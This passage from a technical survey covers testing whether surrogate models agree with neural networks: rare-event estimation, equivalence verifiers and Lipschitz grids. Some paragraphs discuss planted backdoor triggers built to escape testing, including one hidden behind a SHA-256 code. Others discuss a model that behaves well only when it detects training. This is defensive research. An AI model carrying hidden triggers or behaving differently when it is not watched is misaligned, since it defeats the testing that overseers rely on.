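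Heavy use also turns rare events into regular ones. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier et al., 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a behaviour with a probability of one in a million occurs about 2,500 times a day. Three million consecutive agreements would not rule out a disagreement rate just below one in a million.

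The agreement probability is almost irrelevant when an adversary chooses the inputs. Someone who finds one counterexample can submit it repeatedly, and the surrogate and the network will then disagree on every input that person sends. The adversary has changed the input distribution so that all its probability lies on the set B.

Deliberately planted behaviour is the hardest case, because whoever plants it can choose how rare it is. Suppose a network changes its label only when a particular patch of three by three pixels has specific values. With 256 possible values per pixel, a uniformly random image meets this condition about once in 5 · 10^21 draws. If the surrogate is trained and tested on ordinary images, it will not reproduce this behaviour and the test will not reveal the difference.

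Wu and Hilton discuss the related worry that a model might distinguish training from real use and behave well only in training. They suggest testing on a distribution that gives nonzero probability to every input that could occur in use. Dangerous inputs may then be far too rare for random sampling to find, so the proposal depends on better ways of estimating the probability of rare events.

### Checking every input

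If the input space is small enough, the tester can run both models on all of it. Twenty yes-or-no features have about a million combinations. With 30 features there are about a billion, which take 18 minutes at a million comparisons per second. With 60 features, testing every combination at the same rate would take over 36,000 years.

If the inputs are sequences, the tester can check every word up to a certain length. A two-letter alphabet gives about two million words of at most 20 letters. Agreement on all of them doesn't prove agreement on longer words, although these may be very rare under D.

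When it is possible to check every input, doing so is a better way to establish complete agreement than random sampling. If there are M equally likely inputs and the models disagree on one, random draws with replacement need about 3M comparisons to find it with 95% probability. Checking each input once is certain to find it and takes M comparisons.

Most networks have far too many possible inputs to test them all. The collision-avoidance networks have only five inputs, but five 32-bit numbers have about 10^48 combinations. There are about 10^1,888 possible greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels.

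### Proving that two networks are equivalent

With access to the weights, a verifier can reason about whole regions of inputs at once. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, present VeryDiff, a tool for proving that a network still behaves like the original after its developers have removed some of its weights (pruning). It handles two main kinds of equivalence over a region X:

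- ε-equivalence: the outputs of the two networks differ by less than ε for every x in X
- Top-1 equivalence: both networks rank the same class first for every x in X.

Top-1 equivalence means that two models give the same label on every input. Teuber and colleagues proved that deciding it is coNP-complete for networks of ReLU units, which output max(0, z) for an input z. Earlier work had shown the same for ε-equivalence. A disagreement is therefore easy to confirm once found, but every known method for proving that none exists takes exponentially long on some networks.

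VeryDiff describes the possible values at each layer with linear expressions in the inputs. These expressions stay exact through weighted sums, and through any ReLU unit whose input is always positive or always negative in the region. If a unit's input can have either sign, the tool adds an error term wide enough to cover every possible output. At the last layer, it computes upper and lower limits from the expressions. If the limits are too wide to prove the property, it can split the region into smaller parts and try each one.

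The tool also tracks the difference between the two networks, layer by layer. For example, suppose one network computes 2 + x and the other 2 + 0.99x, with x between −1 and 1. Their output ranges are 1 to 3 and 1.01 to 2.99. From these ranges alone, the outputs could differ by as much as 1.99. Tracking the difference directly gives 0.01x, which is never larger than 0.01.

For ε-equivalence, VeryDiff's median speed-up over other tools was more than tenfold in eight of nine comparisons. On pruned networks that classify particle jets for CERN, it was more than 300 times as fast as α,β-CROWN, a leading general-purpose verifier. But tracking differences did not help with Top-1 equivalence, and Teuber and colleagues argue that this is a basic limitation of the approach. When two classes are nearly tied, a tiny difference in the outputs can change the label.

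They therefore propose a third kind of equivalence that takes the network's confidence into account. Suppose each class score differs by less than ε between the two networks. If the first network's top class leads every other class by at least 2ε, the second network must rank the same class first. Classifiers usually turn scores into probabilities with the softmax function, and a top probability of c then guarantees a lead of at least ln(c/(1 − c)). A proof of ε-equivalence with ε = 1 therefore also proves that the labels agree wherever the first network is more than 88.1% confident. For confidence-based equivalence, VeryDiff certified 327% more benchmark queries than α,β-CROWN.

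These methods work best on two networks with similar weights, such as an original and its pruned copy. A decision tree is a very different kind of model, but a verifier can still go through the leaves one by one and try to prove that the network gives the leaf's label to every input in the leaf's box. Most surrogates would fail this check somewhere. If a tree agrees with its network on only 78% of inputs, as the power-grid tree does, a verifier isn't needed to show that the two sometimes disagree.

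Proving agreement on part of the input space can still reduce how much the tester must infer from samples. Suppose a verifier proves agreement on boxes that together have probability 0.9 under D. The tester then runs the SPRT only on draws from outside those boxes. If the test accepts in the running example, disagreement outside the boxes is below 5.5%, so disagreement over all of D is below 0.55%. An adversary also cannot find a disagreement inside the proven boxes.

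Li, Song and Li's SimCert computes two linear functions of the input that bound the difference between the original and compressed networks from above and below. It then calculates a lower limit on the share of inputs for which the difference is at most ε. This limit doesn't depend on which inputs are sampled, but it doesn't prove equivalence, because the difference may exceed ε on some inputs. In its basic form, SimCert also measures the share by volume, which may be very different from the share among inputs that occur in use.

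The limit can be very loose. In a one-dimensional example, x is uniform between −1 and 1, and the difference lies between 0.09x − 0.45 and 0.03x + 0.40. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees only that the difference is within 0.5 for at least 13.9% of inputs. Bernstein's inequality, which also uses the variance, raises this to 23.6%. A direct calculation guarantees 77.8%, because the upper function never exceeds 0.43 and the lower one falls below −0.5 only when x is below −0.556. Such tools use inequalities because direct calculation becomes harder with many input variables.

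### Smoothness and grids

A finite set of samples can also support a claim about every input if the tester knows how fast the outputs can change between samples. Suppose both models output a number, and each of the d input features lies between 0 and 1. Let g(x) = S(x) − N(x), and assume g changes by at most K · h when no feature changes by more than h. K is a Lipschitz constant of g.

The tester divides the input space into cubes with sides of length 2h and compares the models at the centre of each. Every input is then within h of a centre in each feature. If the difference is at most t at all the centres, it follows that

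|g(x)| ≤ t + K · h for every x.

This takes (1/(2h))^d comparisons. The table shows how many comparisons the tester needs to prove that the difference never exceeds 0.1 if it is at most 0.05 at every centre.

| Features | K = 1 | K = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 10^10 |
| 10 | 10^10 | 10^20 |
| 784 | 10^784 | 10^1,568 |

No arrangement of points avoids the exponential growth. If any one of these cubes contains no sample, the difference could rise from zero at its edges to K · h in the middle without breaking the assumption or showing up in the samples.

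The tester also has to know K. Measured slopes give only a lower limit, because the steepest place may lie between the samples. The weights give a safe upper limit, but it is usually so large that the grid becomes impractical. For a network with planted behaviour, assuming a small K means assuming there is no trigger, since a trigger makes the output change abruptly. A decision tree's output jumps at the edges of its leaves, so it has no Lipschitz constant, and the tester would have to use a separate grid inside each leaf.

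### Estimating very rare disagreements

Some methods between ordinary sampling and a universal proof can estimate probabilities well below 1/n. They were not designed for surrogates, but most can in principle treat "S(x) ≠ N(x)" as the rare event.

The oldest idea is importance sampling. The tester draws inputs from another distribution Q, under which disagreements are more common, and corrects for the change:

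Pr[disagreement under D] = average over Q of (D(x)/Q(x)) · (1 − A(x)),

where D(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities of x and A(x) is 1 if the models agree. Suppose all disagreements lie in a known group with probability 1 in 10,000 under D, and the models disagree on 1% of that group. The overall rate is one in a million. Drawing 10,000 inputs from the group yields about 100 disagreements, whereas drawing from D would take about 100 million inputs to yield as many. But if there are other disagreements outside the group, this estimate misses them entirely. Q has to cover every place where the models might disagree.

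Wu and Hilton tested several methods on three small language models with one, two and four layers. The rare event was the model ranking a particular token (a word or part of a word) first, given random input text. They chose tokens with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5, which they had measured with about 4.3 billion samples, and gave each method compute equal to 65,536 runs of the model. Ordinary sampling with that much compute would usually produce no such event.

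Two of the paper's methods use gradients to find inputs that produce the token, then apply importance sampling. Another method instead splits the model's internal activations into two parts and recombines parts from different samples, which turns 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The method treats the two parts as independent, although it only ensures that they are uncorrelated. Importance sampling gave the best results, and both approaches beat ordinary sampling.

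Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that Wu and Hilton's comparison adjusted each method's estimates using the known true probabilities, which a tester would not have in practice. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often returns zero for the rarest tokens because it finds no input that produces them. The recombination method avoids zeros but tends to overestimate.

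GA-AMLS, the paper's own method, breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, a one-in-a-billion event could be the last of nine steps that each have a one-in-ten probability. At each step, the method keeps the activations closest to producing the token, copies them and varies the copies. Its estimates were less biased than the recombination method's but more scattered, and which method scored better depended on how heavily the score penalised underestimates. Underestimating disagreement is usually the worse mistake for someone relying on a surrogate, which favours a method that tends to overestimate.

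Language models often choose their words at random, so a rare event can also come from an unusual response to an ordinary prompt. Liu and colleagues handle this by generating many responses in parallel and pausing at intervals to group the unfinished ones by how likely they seem to lead to the rare event. At each pause, the method copies responses in promising groups and drops some from crowded ones. Each response has a weight, and the weights are adjusted so that copying and dropping don't change a group's total. For example, if a group consists of one response with weight 0.001, ten copies of it get 0.0001 each. The final estimate is the total weight of the responses that end in the rare event.

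Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is correct on average, however the method forms the groups, but a single estimate can still be unreliable. If nothing in an unfinished response helps predict the rare event, the method has no useful way to group the responses, and most runs will return zero. All these methods need some clue about where the rare event lies, and the hidden set B need not provide one.

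Wu and Hilton give the extreme example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function that turns its input into a 256-bit code. Finding an input that gives a particular code is infeasible, but treating the output as random gives an easy estimate of that code's probability, about 1 in 2^256. Estimating the probability of a rare event can therefore be easier than finding an example of it. The same function could also hide a planted trigger. If a network misbehaved only on inputs with one particular code, even someone who could read its weights would have no practical way to find such an input.

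*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest in doing without examples, with a method that runs no inputs through the network. The method starts with a description of the input distribution and calculates how each layer changes the averages, the correlations and some finer features of the distribution. The paper tests it on networks of width 256 with random weights, estimating the probability of a rare event in which a value in the last hidden layer exceeds 3. For probabilities near two in a million, the method had a relative error below 30% using about as much computation as 5,695 ordinary samples, while ordinary sampling with that much computation does worse than guessing zero.

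Wu and colleagues also used the method to train a small network to imitate a larger random one, so it can estimate how far a surrogate is from its network without any samples. Its accuracy guarantees currently cover only networks with random weights, but people want surrogates for trained networks. Wu and colleagues expect that extending the method to trained networks will require a record of the training. If an adversary chose the network, they think the method would need access to the process the adversary used to choose it.
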